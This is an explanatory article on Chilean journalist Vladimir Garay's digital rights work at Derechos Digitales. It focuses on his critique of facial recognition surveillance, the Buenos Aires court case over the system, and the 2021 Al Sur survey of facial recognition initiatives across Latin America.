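# Vladimir Garay and his digital rights work at Derechos Digitales

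## Garay's training, career and role at Derechos Digitales

Vladimir Garay is a Chilean journalist who worked on digital rights at Derechos Digitales, a non-profit in Santiago that defends human rights in digital settings across Latin America. Garay was its director of advocacy and communications in 2022 and its communications director in 2023. Garay had left by August 2026, and probably before August 2024. Most of Garay's published work there is about facial recognition, personal data and the regulation of internet platforms.

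Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy, free expression and due process, as they apply to the internet and other digital technology. In *Banderas rojas* ("Red flags"), a 2022 article for the Universidad de Chile's magazine *Revista Bits de Ciencia*, Garay cited United Nations resolutions to argue that states should protect rights online in the same way as they do in the material world.

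Advocacy is organised work to influence laws, public policy and company practice. Garay's job title in Spanish uses the word *incidencia*, which in everyday use is closer to "impact" than to pleading a cause.

### What Derechos Digitales does

Derechos Digitales dates from 2005. OpenGlobalRights' profile *Claudio Ruiz* names Ruiz as the founder, while *María Paz Canales*, a speaker biography from NIC.br, which runs Brazil's .br domain, lists Canales as one of a group of founders. The two accounts can both be true. *J. Carlos Lara*, a re:publica conference biography of a later co-director, confirms that the organisation is based in Santiago. Its work is regional, and by 2022 most of its permanent staff lived in Latin American countries other than Chile.

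Derechos Digitales' *Annual Report 2023* lists three ways the organization pursues its mission: study, the dissemination of information, and influence on public policies and private practices. Garay's job title in 2022 covered the last two.

Mexico changed its telecommunications law to create a national register of mobile phone users, on the grounds that it would help against extortion and kidnapping. The register would have required 88 million people to hand over sensitive personal data to keep their phones. In February 2022, according to Derechos Digitales' *Reporte Anual 2022*, the organisation and eleven others sent Mexico's Supreme Court an amicus curiae, a brief from someone who is not a party to the case, asking the judges to strike the change down. The judges did so in April. The co-directors called this a victory for local activism, which seems a fair way to assign the credit, since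 Derechos Digitales was one of twelve signatories to a supporting brief.

Derechos Digitales used a wider range of methods during Chile's attempt to write a new constitution in 2021 and 2022. It first ran small focus groups on what people expected of their rights online and used the results to settle its position. Staff then gave presentations to members of the constitutional convention, wrote them technical notes on draft articles, kept in regular contact with them and published columns in the press. Some of the notes were quite narrow. In one, staff reviewed the changes that the convention's harmonisation committee had made to the articles on privacy and the secrecy of communications, and warned that certain edits and omissions would weaken both. Voters rejected the draft in September 2022, so this work did not change the law by that route.

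Companies are targets too. In 2022 Derechos Digitales published the fifth edition of *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* ("Who defends your data?"), which adapts a method from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, to Chilean law and the Chilean market. It compares six telecommunications providers on five points:

- what their privacy policies and contracts commit them to;
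- whether they publish up-to-date transparency reports;
- whether they tell customers when an authority asks for their data;
- whether they have a public guide to how they handle user data;
- whether they have defended users' privacy in court, before regulators or in Congress.

A good deal of the work happens through coalitions. The most important for Garay's career is Al Sur, a consortium of eleven Latin American civil society and academic organisations working on digital rights. Derechos Digitales was one of its founders, manages some of its resources and coordinates research projects for it. The organisation also gives money away. Its Rapid Response Fund, for activists facing a sudden threat to rights online, paid out $165,950 to 21 projects in 2022. (The annual report puts them in nine countries on one page and in twelve on others.)

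Derechos Digitales reported 27 submissions to public consultations, nine new publications and more than 60 international events for that year. These figures measure the organisation's activity, not how many laws changed as a result.

Derechos Digitales had an income of $1,511,750 in 2022, nearly all of it from grants. The Open Society Foundations gave 33 per cent, the Ford Foundation 26 per cent and Internews, an American media development organisation, 17 per cent. Internews was also the channel for a US government programme on internet freedom. In 2023 the Open Society share fell to 8.5 per cent, and Internews became the largest donor. The organisation names no technology company among its donors for either year, though "others" made up 7 per cent of income in 2022 and 17.4 per cent in 2023.

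### What its communications director did

Jamila Venturini and J. Carlos Lara led the organisation as co-executive directors in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 they had directors for public policy, technologies and communications below them, and then coordinators, officers and analysts, nineteen people in all. A small board, with Ruiz as its secretary, oversaw the staff.

The annual reports do not describe Garay's job, so his duties have to be inferred from the organisation's output. In 2022 it produced 56 columns of analysis and 54 newsletters, and appeared in the press more than 60 times. The newsletter had 7,875 subscribers by the end of that year. The staff included two communications officers in 2023, so a director presumably spent part of the time commissioning and editing other people's writing.

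Communications and advocacy overlapped at Derechos Digitales. In 2022, for example, the organisation helped to write three reports on Ecuador and Brazil for the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records. It then ran a social media campaign to spread the recommendations and persuade people that the review was worth using. The organisation continued to combine the two kinds of work after Garay's time there. Wahnish describes in *Anual Report 2025* how it wrote a paper that year on platform workers' rights for the International Labour Conference, and accompanied it with a campaign that included a video in the style of a computer game.

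The communications job also seems to include editing. Garay edited the 2019 edition of *Latin America in a Glimpse*, the organisation's report series on technology and human rights in the region. Catalina Balla, who now holds the communications post, coordinated and reviewed the series' anniversary edition by Venturini, Lara and colleagues (2025) and supervised that year's annual report. However, two editors six years apart are weak evidence that editing is part of the job, and Garay's title when he edited the 2019 edition is unknown.

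By 2023, Garay's title seems to have no longer included advocacy, for reasons that Derechos Digitales did not publish. The author note to Garay's article gives the title as "Director de incidencia y comunicaciones" (director of advocacy and communications). A year later, the Spanish text of the organisation's annual report has only "Director de comunicaciones", and lists Juliana Guerra as advocacy coordinator and Débora Calderón as coordinator for regional advocacy. It is unclear whether the organisation split Garay's post, because Guerra and Calderón were already on the staff in 2022, in a list without titles, and may have been doing the same work then.

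As director, Garay led a department rather than the whole organisation. Canales became executive director in 2017, according to NIC.br, and Venturini and Lara shared the post by 2022.

### Training and dated record

Garay has a degree in social communication and the professional title of journalist from the Universidad de Chile, and a master's degree in Latin American art, thought and culture from the Universidad de Santiago de Chile. A 2022 author note lists these qualifications without dates. No published source explains how Garay moved from these studies into digital rights.

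Garay's training as a journalist was not unusual for Derechos Digitales. Lawyers and systems engineers make up much of the team on the staff page *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*, stored in August 2026, but Venturini, Balla and one of the communications officers also trained as journalists. Garay's master's degree in the arts and ideas of Latin America is more unusual.

The first firm date for Garay's work at Derechos Digitales is January 2020, when Derechos Digitales (2020) published the 2019 edition of *Latin America in a Glimpse* with Garay as editor. Garay must have joined by then, but the annual reports don't include a start date or any earlier job titles.

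That edition reviews the year by theme. Guerra wrote the opening chapter, on feminism and technology, which gives a fair idea of the material Garay was editing. It covers dozens of small projects, including a chat line offering legal and psychological advice to women facing violence on social networks, a test from the Paraguayan group Tedic that helped students recognise such violence, and a volunteer map of streets named after women in Latin American and Spanish cities. Guerra argues that online abuse extends an exclusion that already exists offline, and that technology should strengthen networks of people and never the reverse. Garay wrote the second chapter, on facial recognition.

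The series has since moved away from that format. Derechos Digitales' *Memoria anual 2024* still describes it as a yearly account of what mattered most in technology and human rights in the region, but the newest instalment, *Latin America in a Glimpse* (late 2026), is a podcast of six true stories made with the Argentine magazine *Anfibia*.

Garay and Venturini wrote *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, a 2021 regional study for the Al Sur consortium. Researchers at the consortium's member organisations collected the data.

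The most complete records of Garay's career are from 2022. That year's staff list gives no titles, but its punctuation groups him with Michel de Souza, the public policy director, and Miguel Flores, who was technologies director a year later. The records from 2022 also include the article in *Revista Bits de Ciencia*, which criticised a Senate bill on digital platforms, and two media appearances.

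On 6 May, Garay and Michelle Bordachar, a public policy analyst at Derechos Digitales, published a column on leaks of personal data for CIPER, a Chilean centre for investigative journalism. They complained that the authorities responded so weakly each time that people were coming to see leaks as normal, and that hardly any now attracted much attention. In the opening message of their annual report, the organisation's co-directors linked to the column when they called Chile's data protection law ineffective.

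The other is an interview with the Brazilian outlet Núcleo, published on 29 November, about what Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter meant for the Global South. Garay said the greatest harm would fall on users from groups long silenced in public debate because of their gender, race, ethnicity or sexuality, who were now more exposed. He made this judgement about a month after the sale, and the passage the organisation reprinted contains no data on abuse before and after the sale.

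Derechos Digitales sent people to many conferences, but the delegates it names for 2022 are staff members other than Garay. Bordachar attended the World Intellectual Property Organization's copyright committee in Geneva, De Souza went to the International Telecommunication Union's main conference in Bucharest, and Canales spoke at a seminar on privacy and trade. Venturini and Lara represented the organisation in Addis Ababa at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, where Venturini addressed the opening session. This suggests that Garay's public role was in print and in the press. Garay may still have spoken at some of the 60 or so events, since the organisation gives names for only a handful.

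Vladimir Cortés, who also works on free expression and platforms in Latin America, has no connection with Garay's career. The programme of the 2025 Internet Governance Forum lists Cortés as a director at the campaign group Digital Action.

Garay was still on the staff in 2023. Derechos Digitales' staff list for 2024 includes people who left during the year, the earliest in May, but not Garay. Garay therefore probably left in late 2023 or the first weeks of 2024, though no announcement confirms this. Balla was communications director by the end of 2024 and still held the post in August 2026. There is no public record of what Garay has done since leaving.

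## Garay's case against facial recognition in public places

In November 2019, Derechos Digitales released Garay's chapter against facial recognition ahead of the rest of that year's *Latin America in a Glimpse* (Garay, 2019). Garay argues that the technology's mistakes harm innocent people, and that a system that made no mistakes would let its operators watch, record and examine every movement, which he calls an Orwellian dystopia. Better accuracy therefore does not answer the objection, because it reduces the first danger but increases the second. He adds that secrecy, and laws written for other purposes, make both dangers worse in Latin America. He does not explicitly call for a ban in the chapter, though he mentions four US cities that had adopted one.

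### How a system works and where it can fail

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces. Garrido Iglesias and Becker Castellaro (2017), in *La biometría en Chile y sus riesgos*, explain that the software can use the distances between eyes, nose and mouth to build a geometric model of a face, called a template. Verification compares one face with one template to check that people are who they say they are. Identification compares one face with every template in a database to find out who somebody is. A police system that looks for fugitives in a crowd has to do identification, which is much harder than verification.

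Buenos Aires switched on a system of this kind, the Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos (Fugitive Facial Recognition System), in April 2019. The court rulings in MPD's *Nuevas tecnologías y derecho* (2023), a digest from Argentina's public defender's office, describe most of the steps from camera to arrest. Abel's *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (2026), an article for the news site AgendAR, explains how the city filled the database.

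1. The software took the identity numbers on the CONARC, the national list of people with warrants or court summonses against them. It then fetched each person's biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify someone) from the national population registry. A wrong number on the list put an innocent person's face in the database. A court that was slow to report a cancelled warrant left a face there too long.
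2. Cameras filmed everyone who passed. Poor light or a bad angle can spoil an image.
3. Software at the police monitoring centre compared the faces with the database. Two images of one person are never identical, so the operator has to set a tolerance. A loose setting flags more innocent people, and a strict one misses more fugitives.
4. The system sent the police an alert when it found a match. An alert means only that two faces are probably the same, but an officer may take it for a certainty.
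5. Officers stopped the person. They could still catch an error at this point, if they were willing to doubt the alert.

Garay's chapter opens with the case of Guillermo Ibarrola. Two policemen detained him at Retiro, the main bus terminal in Buenos Aires, because a facial recognition system had identified him as the man behind a 2016 robbery in Bahía Blanca, a city he had never visited. He told them there must be a mistake, but they did not doubt the match and held him for six days. The error came to light only when he was already on his way to a provincial prison.

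The software may well have recognised the right face, although Garay presents this as a mistake by the machine. In *Reconocimiento facial*, an article for the newspaper *Clarín*, Brodersen (2025) reports that Ibarrola had the same name as the fugitive. If somebody had entered the wrong Ibarrola's identity number on the list, the system would have loaded his face and then matched it correctly. The official in charge of the list told the court that false personal data and late updates could cause wrongful arrests, which he also called "false positives". Strictly, a false positive is a match between two different people, and better software reduces only that kind of error. The police would probably have arrested Ibarrola even with perfect software, so his arrest may support Garay's conclusion more strongly than Garay's own account suggests.

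### The evidence from five countries

Garay interviewed people at partner organisations and reported what happened when some of those organisations formally requested documents or data under transparency law. This method is good for showing secrecy, because a refusal is direct evidence of it, but weaker for showing harm. Everyone he interviewed is a critic, and he includes no response from police or suppliers.

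The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC), an Argentine civil rights group, told Garay that about 200 cameras in Buenos Aires used facial recognition software. ADC had asked the city which underground stations had the cameras, but the city refused to answer, citing security.

Paraguay's government was even more secretive. The telecommunications regulator bought a facial recognition system for Asunción's historic centre, airport and bus terminals through a closed tender, using money from a fund meant for connectivity, and then donated it to the Interior Ministry. The digital rights group Tedic asked where the cameras were, which database they used and whether anyone had assessed the impact beforehand. The ministry sent information Tedic already had and withheld the rest on national security grounds. Paraguayan law allows this only where a statute expressly makes the information secret,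 and Garay says none did. Three appeal judges nevertheless sided with the ministry.

In Bolivia, the problem was that the government bought the equipment for Bol-110, a surveillance and emergency programme, before the legislature approved the project. The government presented Bol-110 in August 2019, with technology from a Chinese state company and $105 million from a Chinese bank. The programme would have required the police, the health system, civil defence and the fire service to share information with it, in a country that had no data protection law. An interviewee from the group Internet Bolivia suggested that the lender's wishes explained the government's hurry, but said this was speculation.

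Chile's main case involved a private company, the shopping centre chain Mall Plaza. It installed facial recognition for security at one site in late 2018 and announced in 2019 that it would extend the system to others. Chilean law let a company process sensitive data only with legal authority, with the person's consent or for certain health benefits. Garay writes that biometric data undoubtedly count as sensitive, and cites Garrido Iglesias and Becker Castellaro. They reach the same conclusion because the law's definition covers physical characteristics, but they note that neither the courts nor the legislature had expressly addressed the question.

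The fare-card systems in the chapter need only verify that the passenger is the cardholder, not search a list of suspects. Valparaíso's metro used facial recognition to stop students and older people from lending out their reduced-fare cards. São Paulo did much the same on its public transport and blocked more than 300,000 cards in two years. The most worrying error in such checks is a failure to recognise the rightful holder. Garay gives an example from Argentina's digital identity scheme, where ADC had heard of people the software did not recognise, who could only try again. The second half of his argument, about watching every movement, applies less directly to fare cards. However, São Paulo was also abolishing anonymous cards, and a card linked to a name and address can record a person's journeys without any camera. Garay worried most about migrants and homeless people, who might be unable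 to register and so lose access to transport.

### What the error figures measure

Garay reports that Chile's investigative police tested the Mall Plaza software and found a false positive rate of 90 per cent, and that trials by London's Metropolitan Police between 2016 and 2018 produced a rate of 96 per cent. He does not explain whether these figures are the share of alerts that were wrong or the share of innocent people whom the system flagged.

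The share of alerts that are wrong can be much higher than the share of innocent people who are wrongly flagged, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which is about 100 people. About 100 of its 109 alerts, or 92 per cent, are therefore wrong, even though it did not flag 99.9 per cent of innocent people. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

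| Among 100,000 passers-by | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong | Share of innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wanted people | 9 | 100 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 10 wanted people, with a tenth of the false matches | 9 | 10 | 53% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 wanted people, with the original software | 900 | 99 | 10% | 0.1% |

London's 96 per cent is almost certainly a share of alerts. The police could hardly have continued the trials for two years with a system that flagged 96 per cent of innocent people. Mall Plaza's 90 per cent is probably a share of alerts too, though this is less certain because a test on a small set of faces could in principle produce an error rate that high.

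On this reading, the figures are little help in judging the quality of the software unless one also knows how many wanted people walked past. Garay uses the London figure to argue that some products are worse than others, and that a government should reveal which one it is buying. The demand is reasonable, but the figure does not support it well, since the same product would score much better in a crowd with more wanted people. The figure is more useful as a warning to police officers. If 24 out of 25 alerts point to the wrong person, an alert alone is a poor reason to detain anyone.

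An average can also hide differences between groups. Garay cites a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with people who had committed crimes. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. He also cites the researcher Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades project as proof that commercial products have trouble identifying women of colour. Gender Shades tested software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's, so it is only indirect evidence about matching faces to names.

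### The case for police use

Diego Santilli, then deputy head of the Buenos Aires city government, gave the basic argument for the system when he announced it in 2019. According to El Cronista's *El polémico plan del Gobierno que usa cámaras para reconocer delincuentes*, he said no human being could remember the thousands of faces on the wanted list. The city already had the cameras and monitoring centres, and software would let it use them to find people wanted by the courts.

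El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei* quotes his successor, Emmanuel Ferrario, as saying in 2022 that facial recognition had led to the arrest of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists. This is hard to believe, because Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) reports that 1,648 people in all were detained through the system. The CONARC also includes people who had only failed to answer a summons, or whose whereabouts a judge wanted to know.

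Canal Abierto's figures actually make a better case for the city than Ferrario's do. Of the 1,648 people, 141 had no warrant against them, which leaves about 1,500 whom the courts did want. That is a lot of arrests for a system that ran for about a year. It also means that roughly one detention in twelve was a mistake. (This is a share of detentions. The share of wrong alerts may have been higher, since officers can dismiss an alert before they detain anyone.)

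Nobody in this debate seems to have shown how many of those 1,500 people the police would have caught anyway. Carolina Martínez Elebi, who co-wrote a 2025 study for the Al Sur consortium, told Brodersen that focused police work, measures under a court order and ordinary cameras could find fugitives with far less intrusion. She gave no figures in the interview. Without a comparison between these methods and facial recognition, neither side can say how much safety the city gets in return for the wrongful arrests.

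Operators other than the police have less evidence for their systems. Mall Plaza announced the expansion of its system after violent robberies, but Garay gives no figure for robberies prevented. São Paulo's figure of 300,000 blocked cards is a count of the operator's own decisions, and it is unclear how many of the blocked passengers were misusing a card. For Valparaíso, Garay found no public figure for the money lost to borrowed cards or for the cost of the cameras.

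Officials also have a reply to the second half of Garay's argument. Santilli promised that the system would search only for people wanted by the courts, and a city resolution required officials to destroy the data once a court order had lapsed. In principle, a system that followed those rules would not record everybody's movements, however accurate it was. The Buenos Aires court case tested whether the city had followed them.

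### The Buenos Aires system in court

The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a group of lawyers and technologists, sued the city in 2020. The first judge dismissed the case because ODIA had not shown harm to any particular person. An appeals court revived it in August 2021, ruling that the system could affect everyone who walked past a camera.

In April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered the city to suspend the system, which the city had already stopped using. According to figures in the ruling, which MPD reprints, the list of wanted people had about 40,000 entries. Between April 2019 and March 2022 the city asked the population registry for biometric data 9.9 million times, or about 250 times for every entry on the list. A court-ordered inspection then found 15,459 people in the system's search engine who were not on the wanted list, according to Amnesty International's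 *Estado de vigilancia* (2026). Somebody had also deleted 356 records by hand, so nobody can find out why the system had been looking for those people.

The city promised a narrow search, then searched for thousands of people whom no court had asked it to find. This is the best evidence for the second half of Garay's argument, and it emerged more than two years after he made it. It does not depend on the software making mistakes.

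In July 2022, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022), the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's appeal against the suspension. Two months later a new judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the way the city had introduced the system was unconstitutional. The city had blamed the errors on the national list rather than its own software, but Liberatori held that the system had to be judged as a whole. The city also cited an audit agreement with the Universidad de La Plata, signed two years after the launch, but she held that it could not replace the oversight bodies required by law.

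Liberatori did not go as far as Garay, because she objected to the premature launch and the lack of controls rather than to facial recognition itself. She wrote that the city could restart the system once it had working oversight bodies, a register of its video surveillance data, a study of the impact on personal data and a public debate. ODIA and the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), a human rights group that had joined the suit, had won but appealed anyway, arguing that no oversight could make the system acceptable because the cameras would still capture every passing face. Garay's argument leads to the same conclusion. Derechos Digitales had also sent the court a brief, *Amicus curiae en relación con el expediente 182908/2020-0*, which gives the organisation's view of the case and not necessarily Garay's own.

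In April 2023 the appeals chamber rejected the appeals of the city and the public prosecutor. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023) reports that the chamber barred the city from restarting the system until it met a series of requirements, so a restart remained possible. In February 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*, a court kept the system off because the city and its opponents had not agreed on how to audit it.

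The system was hard to inspect partly because of how the city had bought it. A local company, Danaide, had installed it, and Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court* names NtechLab as the reported supplier of the software. Danaide told the court that it held only a commercial licence and could not provide information about another firm's product. Garay had raised a related problem in 2019, when he complained that governments would not name their suppliers.

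Two recent investigations suggest that the secrecy has not eased. According to Brodersen, the Al Sur study found six active systems in Argentina, up from four in 2021, and reported difficulty getting details of the contracts. When Amnesty International asked Buenos Aires about its enlarged camera network in 2026, the city withheld the locations, citing public security, much as it had with ADC seven years earlier. Neither investigation measured error rates, so the published accuracy figures for Buenos Aires still date from the years when the system was running.

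Amnesty International looked for the harm that Garay expected from a facial recognition system that works. Its researchers interviewed 21 journalists, activists, pensioners and young people in Buenos Aires in late 2025. Some had stopped going to certain demonstrations or had become more careful about what they posted because they believed the state was watching them. The sample is small and leans towards people who protest, and they were reacting to drones, police and social media monitoring as well as facial recognition. The findings still fit Garay's argument, since people can change their behaviour even if the software never misidentifies them.

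Abel reports that by October 2026 the court had lifted the suspension on condition that the system could be audited, and the parties were discussing what kind of audit to have. The simplest kind compares the system's inputs with its outputs, and could show whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. A second kind examines the data and their effect on privacy. The most thorough kind takes the system apart and tests each module. The court has also barred the contractor from training its own AI on the city's footage.

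The city now wants a different supplier and a new procedure, in which judges would request each search and the software would no longer load the national list automatically. This would fix much of what went wrong at the first step, including the thousands of searches without a court order, but the cameras would still scan everyone who passed. Abel says the city has reportedly already hired the new supplier, the American company Clearview AI, and describes it as more transparent. Amnesty International accuses Clearview of exploiting biometric data on a massive scale without a sufficient legal basis.

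## The 2021 survey of facial recognition in nine countries

Garay's 2019 chapter relied on interviews with partner organisations in a few countries. In 2021 he and Jamila Venturini wrote up a more systematic survey by the Al Sur consortium, which found 38 government initiatives using facial recognition in nine Latin American countries. The Spanish subtitle of their write-up calls facial recognition "una tecnología perversa" (a perverse technology). Venturini and Garay argue that governments introduced these systems with little public debate and often without a clear legal basis, and that the dispute over them is political rather than technical. They demand transparency and democratic control, but not a ban.

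### Who did the work

Garay wrote the text with Venturini, and the two share responsibility for interpreting the data. Seven members of the Al Sur consortium proposed the method, and thirteen researchers from ten of its eleven members collected the data. They included Garay's colleague Michelle Bordachar, but not Garay. María Paz Canales of Derechos Digitales, Juan Diego Castañeda of the Colombian group Fundación Karisma and Cristin León of Al Sur reviewed the text. Castañeda had also helped collect the data, and the credits list no reviewer from outside the consortium.

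According to the study's companion website, by Al Sur, the study was funded by the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that gets most of its money from the US Congress. The funding is relevant because the nationality of suppliers is one of the study's main subjects. Some of the companies it criticises most are Chinese, though it also criticises French and British companies.

### How the survey worked

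In April and May 2021 the researchers filled in a standard form for each initiative. They recorded its purpose, start date, supplier and type of contract, and whether it was still running. They also noted whether any law authorised it, whether the public had a say beforehand, whether anyone had studied its impact on privacy or human rights, whether an external audit was planned, and whether there were records of abuse. Their sources were access-to-information requests, interviews with officials and companies, web searches, and other activists and journalists.

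This is a good way to establish that a system exists, who won the contract and which law officials rely on. It is less reliable for showing that something did not happen. If a form records no impact study, there may have been none, or the agency may not have disclosed it.

Venturini and Garay acknowledge that the list is incomplete. It leaves out shops, shopping centres and private banks, so Mall Plaza, the main Chilean case in Garay's 2019 chapter, does not appear. The Al Sur consortium's members come from eight countries, according to Brodersen, and the survey covers those eight plus Costa Rica. Bolivia is missing, though Garay had written about its Bol-110 programme two years earlier.

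The researchers probably missed some government systems. *Uso de sistemas de reconocimiento facial y ciberpatrullaje en contextos de protesta* (Camacho Gutiérrez, 2025), a Derechos Digitales submission to a UN rapporteur, cites a press report that Argentina's federal forces had been testing a Russian program called LUNA since 2018. LUNA is not among the four Argentine initiatives in the 2021 survey.

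The form also had a space for abuses but none for arrests, crimes prevented or error rates. The survey therefore can't show whether the technology helps the police, as Santilli in Buenos Aires and other officials say it does.

### What the researchers found

Of the 38 initiatives, 22 were active, 5 had stopped, 3 were pilots and 8 were still being set up. Only 7 dated from before 2018. The table lists the number in each country and some of the suppliers the researchers identified.

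| Country | Initiatives | Some of the suppliers named |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 10 | Enel Distribución Chile (part of an Italian group) |
| Brazil | 6 | Admobilize (US), Facewatch (UK), Serpro (Brazilian state company) |
| Colombia | 5 | IDEMIA (France), Herta Security (Spain) |
| Argentina | 4 | NEC (Japan), IDEMIA (France), Datys (Cuba), Danaide (Argentina) |
| Costa Rica | 3 | IDEMIA (France), Veridos (Germany) |
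| Mexico | 3 | Dahua and Hikvision (China) |
| Panama | 3 | Huawei (China), General Dynamics Mission Systems (Canada) |
| Paraguay | 3 | Two Paraguayan companies |
| Peru | 1 | Desarrollos Terrestres (Peru) |

These counts are a poor measure of how closely each country watches its people, because the initiatives vary widely in size. The Peruvian initiative covers a single commercial district in Lima, while one in the Mexican state of Coahuila involves 300 cameras in 11 cities.

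Most of the initiatives were for policing. The researchers classed 30 of the 38 as public security and 31 as surveillance of public spaces, with 7 in transport, 3 in social assistance and 3 in migration (an initiative can have several purposes). Ten controlled access to economic, social and cultural rights, such as state benefits. In Brazil, for example, pensioners have to prove once a year that they are alive, and an app was going to let them do this by sending a selfie for comparison with a stored photograph, but someone could lose their pension if the match failed.

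Courts blocked two of the five initiatives that stopped, both in São Paulo's metro. Chile withdrew a third, an app for issuing digital identity passwords, after faults and security problems. The other two never came into operation. One was for Bogotá's buses, and the other was a Chilean scheme against fare evasion on Santiago's buses and Valparaíso's metro. Garay's 2019 chapter, however, describes the Valparaíso metro as already using facial recognition to check reduced-fare cards. These may be separate schemes, but Venturini and Garay do not explain the difference.

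The researchers found no law or regulation supporting 24 of the 38 initiatives (63 per cent). They found one for each of the other 14, but most of those rules were about something else, such as ordinary video cameras or fare evasion, and officials had interpreted them broadly. So at most six initiatives had a legal basis that specifically mentioned facial recognition or biometric data. One of the study's three examples was a Colombian bill that the Constitutional Court was still reviewing.

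A website of UNAM, Mexico's national university, has a summary of Venturini and Garay's study that sometimes mistakenly gives the total as 32. With 14 out of 32, only 56 per cent would lack a legal basis, but the study's figure is more than 60 per cent. Local experts also told the researchers that none of the rules used to justify these systems dealt properly with human rights, though the summary describes the three examples as adequate regulation.

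The original also contains errors. It gives the total as 40 in a passage on audits, and it counts one public consultation and one impact study in the main text but two of each in the conclusion. Both counts are very small, and some of the cases are counted generously. The impact study in Buenos Aires was a statement by the city that it had run tests to reduce errors. None of the three audits was an independent audit of a working system. They were a promise by Bogotá's mayor, a university's inspection of equipment for the bus network's facial recognition system, which never worked, and a committee of Buenos Aires legislators.

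### Who supplied the systems

Local companies often won the contracts and installed the equipment, but the software generally came from abroad, which makes it harder for a government to know what it has bought. In an extreme case, Bogotá signed a contract worth about $3.1 million in 2015 for its bus system, but the cameras could identify people only by comparing them with a database of photographs that did not exist. Investigators later brought charges against two former officials for ignoring warnings about this, but the case closed in 2021.

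Venturini and Garay are most worried about suppliers with poor human rights records. Coahuila gave Dahua a contract of about $29 million without a tender. The United States had sanctioned Dahua in 2019 over its part in the persecution of Muslims in China. The company told the press it had "tropicalised" its algorithms to recognise the "Mexican phenotype", which Venturini and Garay take as a hint that it had trained them on Mexicans' data. China funded Huawei's $9.3 million system in Panama with a loan that Panama does not have to repay.

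The study also lists corruption allegations against local suppliers, but these vary in strength. One Colombian consortium faced four proceedings for allegedly failing to fulfil its police contract and won them all.

The largest gap in the supplier data is in Chile, which had the most initiatives. The researchers could identify suppliers for only one of its ten initiatives, in the municipality of San Joaquín, mainly because public bodies were slow to answer their requests. The survey therefore can't show which foreign companies dominate the region.

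### A ban or regulation

Venturini and Garay conclude that facial recognition is a political argument about what sort of society people want, rather than a technical problem. They demand transparency, and democratic debate with broad participation before governments adopt such systems. They also want strict controls, including tests of legality, necessity and proportionality.

The survey supports them on the lack of debate, but several of the failures it describes were technical, including those of the Bogotá cameras and the Chilean app. Technical knowledge also affects who has political control. Tomás Pomar, the president of ODIA, the group that took the Buenos Aires system to court, told Abel that governments lose the ability to audit their own tools when they merely license software.

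The survey's demands are milder than the word "perverse" in its title suggests. If facial recognition in public places is perverse in itself, being open about it will not fix that. Venturini and Garay mention bans and moratoriums elsewhere, and experts who favour them, without explicitly joining the call. They also accept that a specific law could help if it aimed to prevent harm to people's rights, although they think most attempts so far have aimed more to legitimise the technology.

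Buenos Aires came closest to regulated use of facial recognition. It had a law on video surveillance and, nominally, a committee to monitor the system, and civil society groups had written to the legislature about a bill on the system. The court case showed that the city still broke its own rules.

This shows that written rules are not enough, but it is not a fair test of regulation with working oversight. The city legislature approved its law on the system, which provided for the committee, in October 2020, about eighteen months after the launch. By then the system was near or past the end of its working life. According to Pomar, nobody was monitoring the city's requests to the population registry, and he called such monitoring a basic precaution. An inspector with access to the logs would surely have noticed the number of requests.

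Brazil offers some evidence on each side. A 2018 order allowed the traffic authority to collect biometric data for driving licences. One lawsuit has since challenged the sharing of licence data with the intelligence agency, and another has challenged the use of the database to offer facial recognition to public bodies and companies. These are allegations, but they show how data a government collects for one purpose can become useful for others. In São Paulo's metro, however, existing law was enough to stop a system that read passengers' faces and emotions. The consumer group Idec sued, a court halted the data collection in 2018, and the operator later had to pay 100,000 reais in collective damages. This didn't require a ban, but it did depend on someone finding out about the system and going to court.

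Some critics argue that better oversight can't make facial recognition surveillance acceptable. Carolina Martínez Elebi, who co-wrote Al Sur's later study, told Brodersen that such surveillance can't meet inter-American human rights standards because it has to identify and record the whole population indiscriminately. She said it therefore fails the tests of necessity and proportionality, and governments should ban it in public spaces. Venturini and Garay demand the same two tests, so their demands support a ban for anyone who accepts her premise.

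Her premise is open to dispute, since a system could immediately delete every face that does not match. The survey does not settle whether briefly checking everyone in the street is itself too intrusive, and a survey probably cannot settle that question.

Amnesty International, in *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), recommends combining the two approaches. It wants Argentina to ban biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and to suspend any other surveillance tool that lacks a specific legal basis, an impact assessment or outside oversight. A similar combination would suit the range of systems in the survey, because a ban on scanning crowds would not cover the Brazilian pension app, which needs its own rules and another way for people to prove their identity.

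Both approaches depend on knowing what governments are using. Gullo and Alimonti (2026) report in *EFF, TEDIC and CEJIL Challenge Secrecy in the Use of Face Recognition* that Tedic and two other organisations have taken a complaint about Paraguay's secrecy to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

### From 38 initiatives to 83

Al Sur's later study, by Xavier Ibarreche, Camila Di Lorenzo and Martínez Elebi, covers 83 initiatives in 15 countries. Ibarreche told Brodersen that the team rechecked the original 38 and added 45 new ones. The higher total does not mean that the use of facial recognition more than doubled, because it includes systems that had already stopped by 2021 and the team looked at more countries. Some of the additions may also be older systems that the first survey missed, as it missed LUNA.

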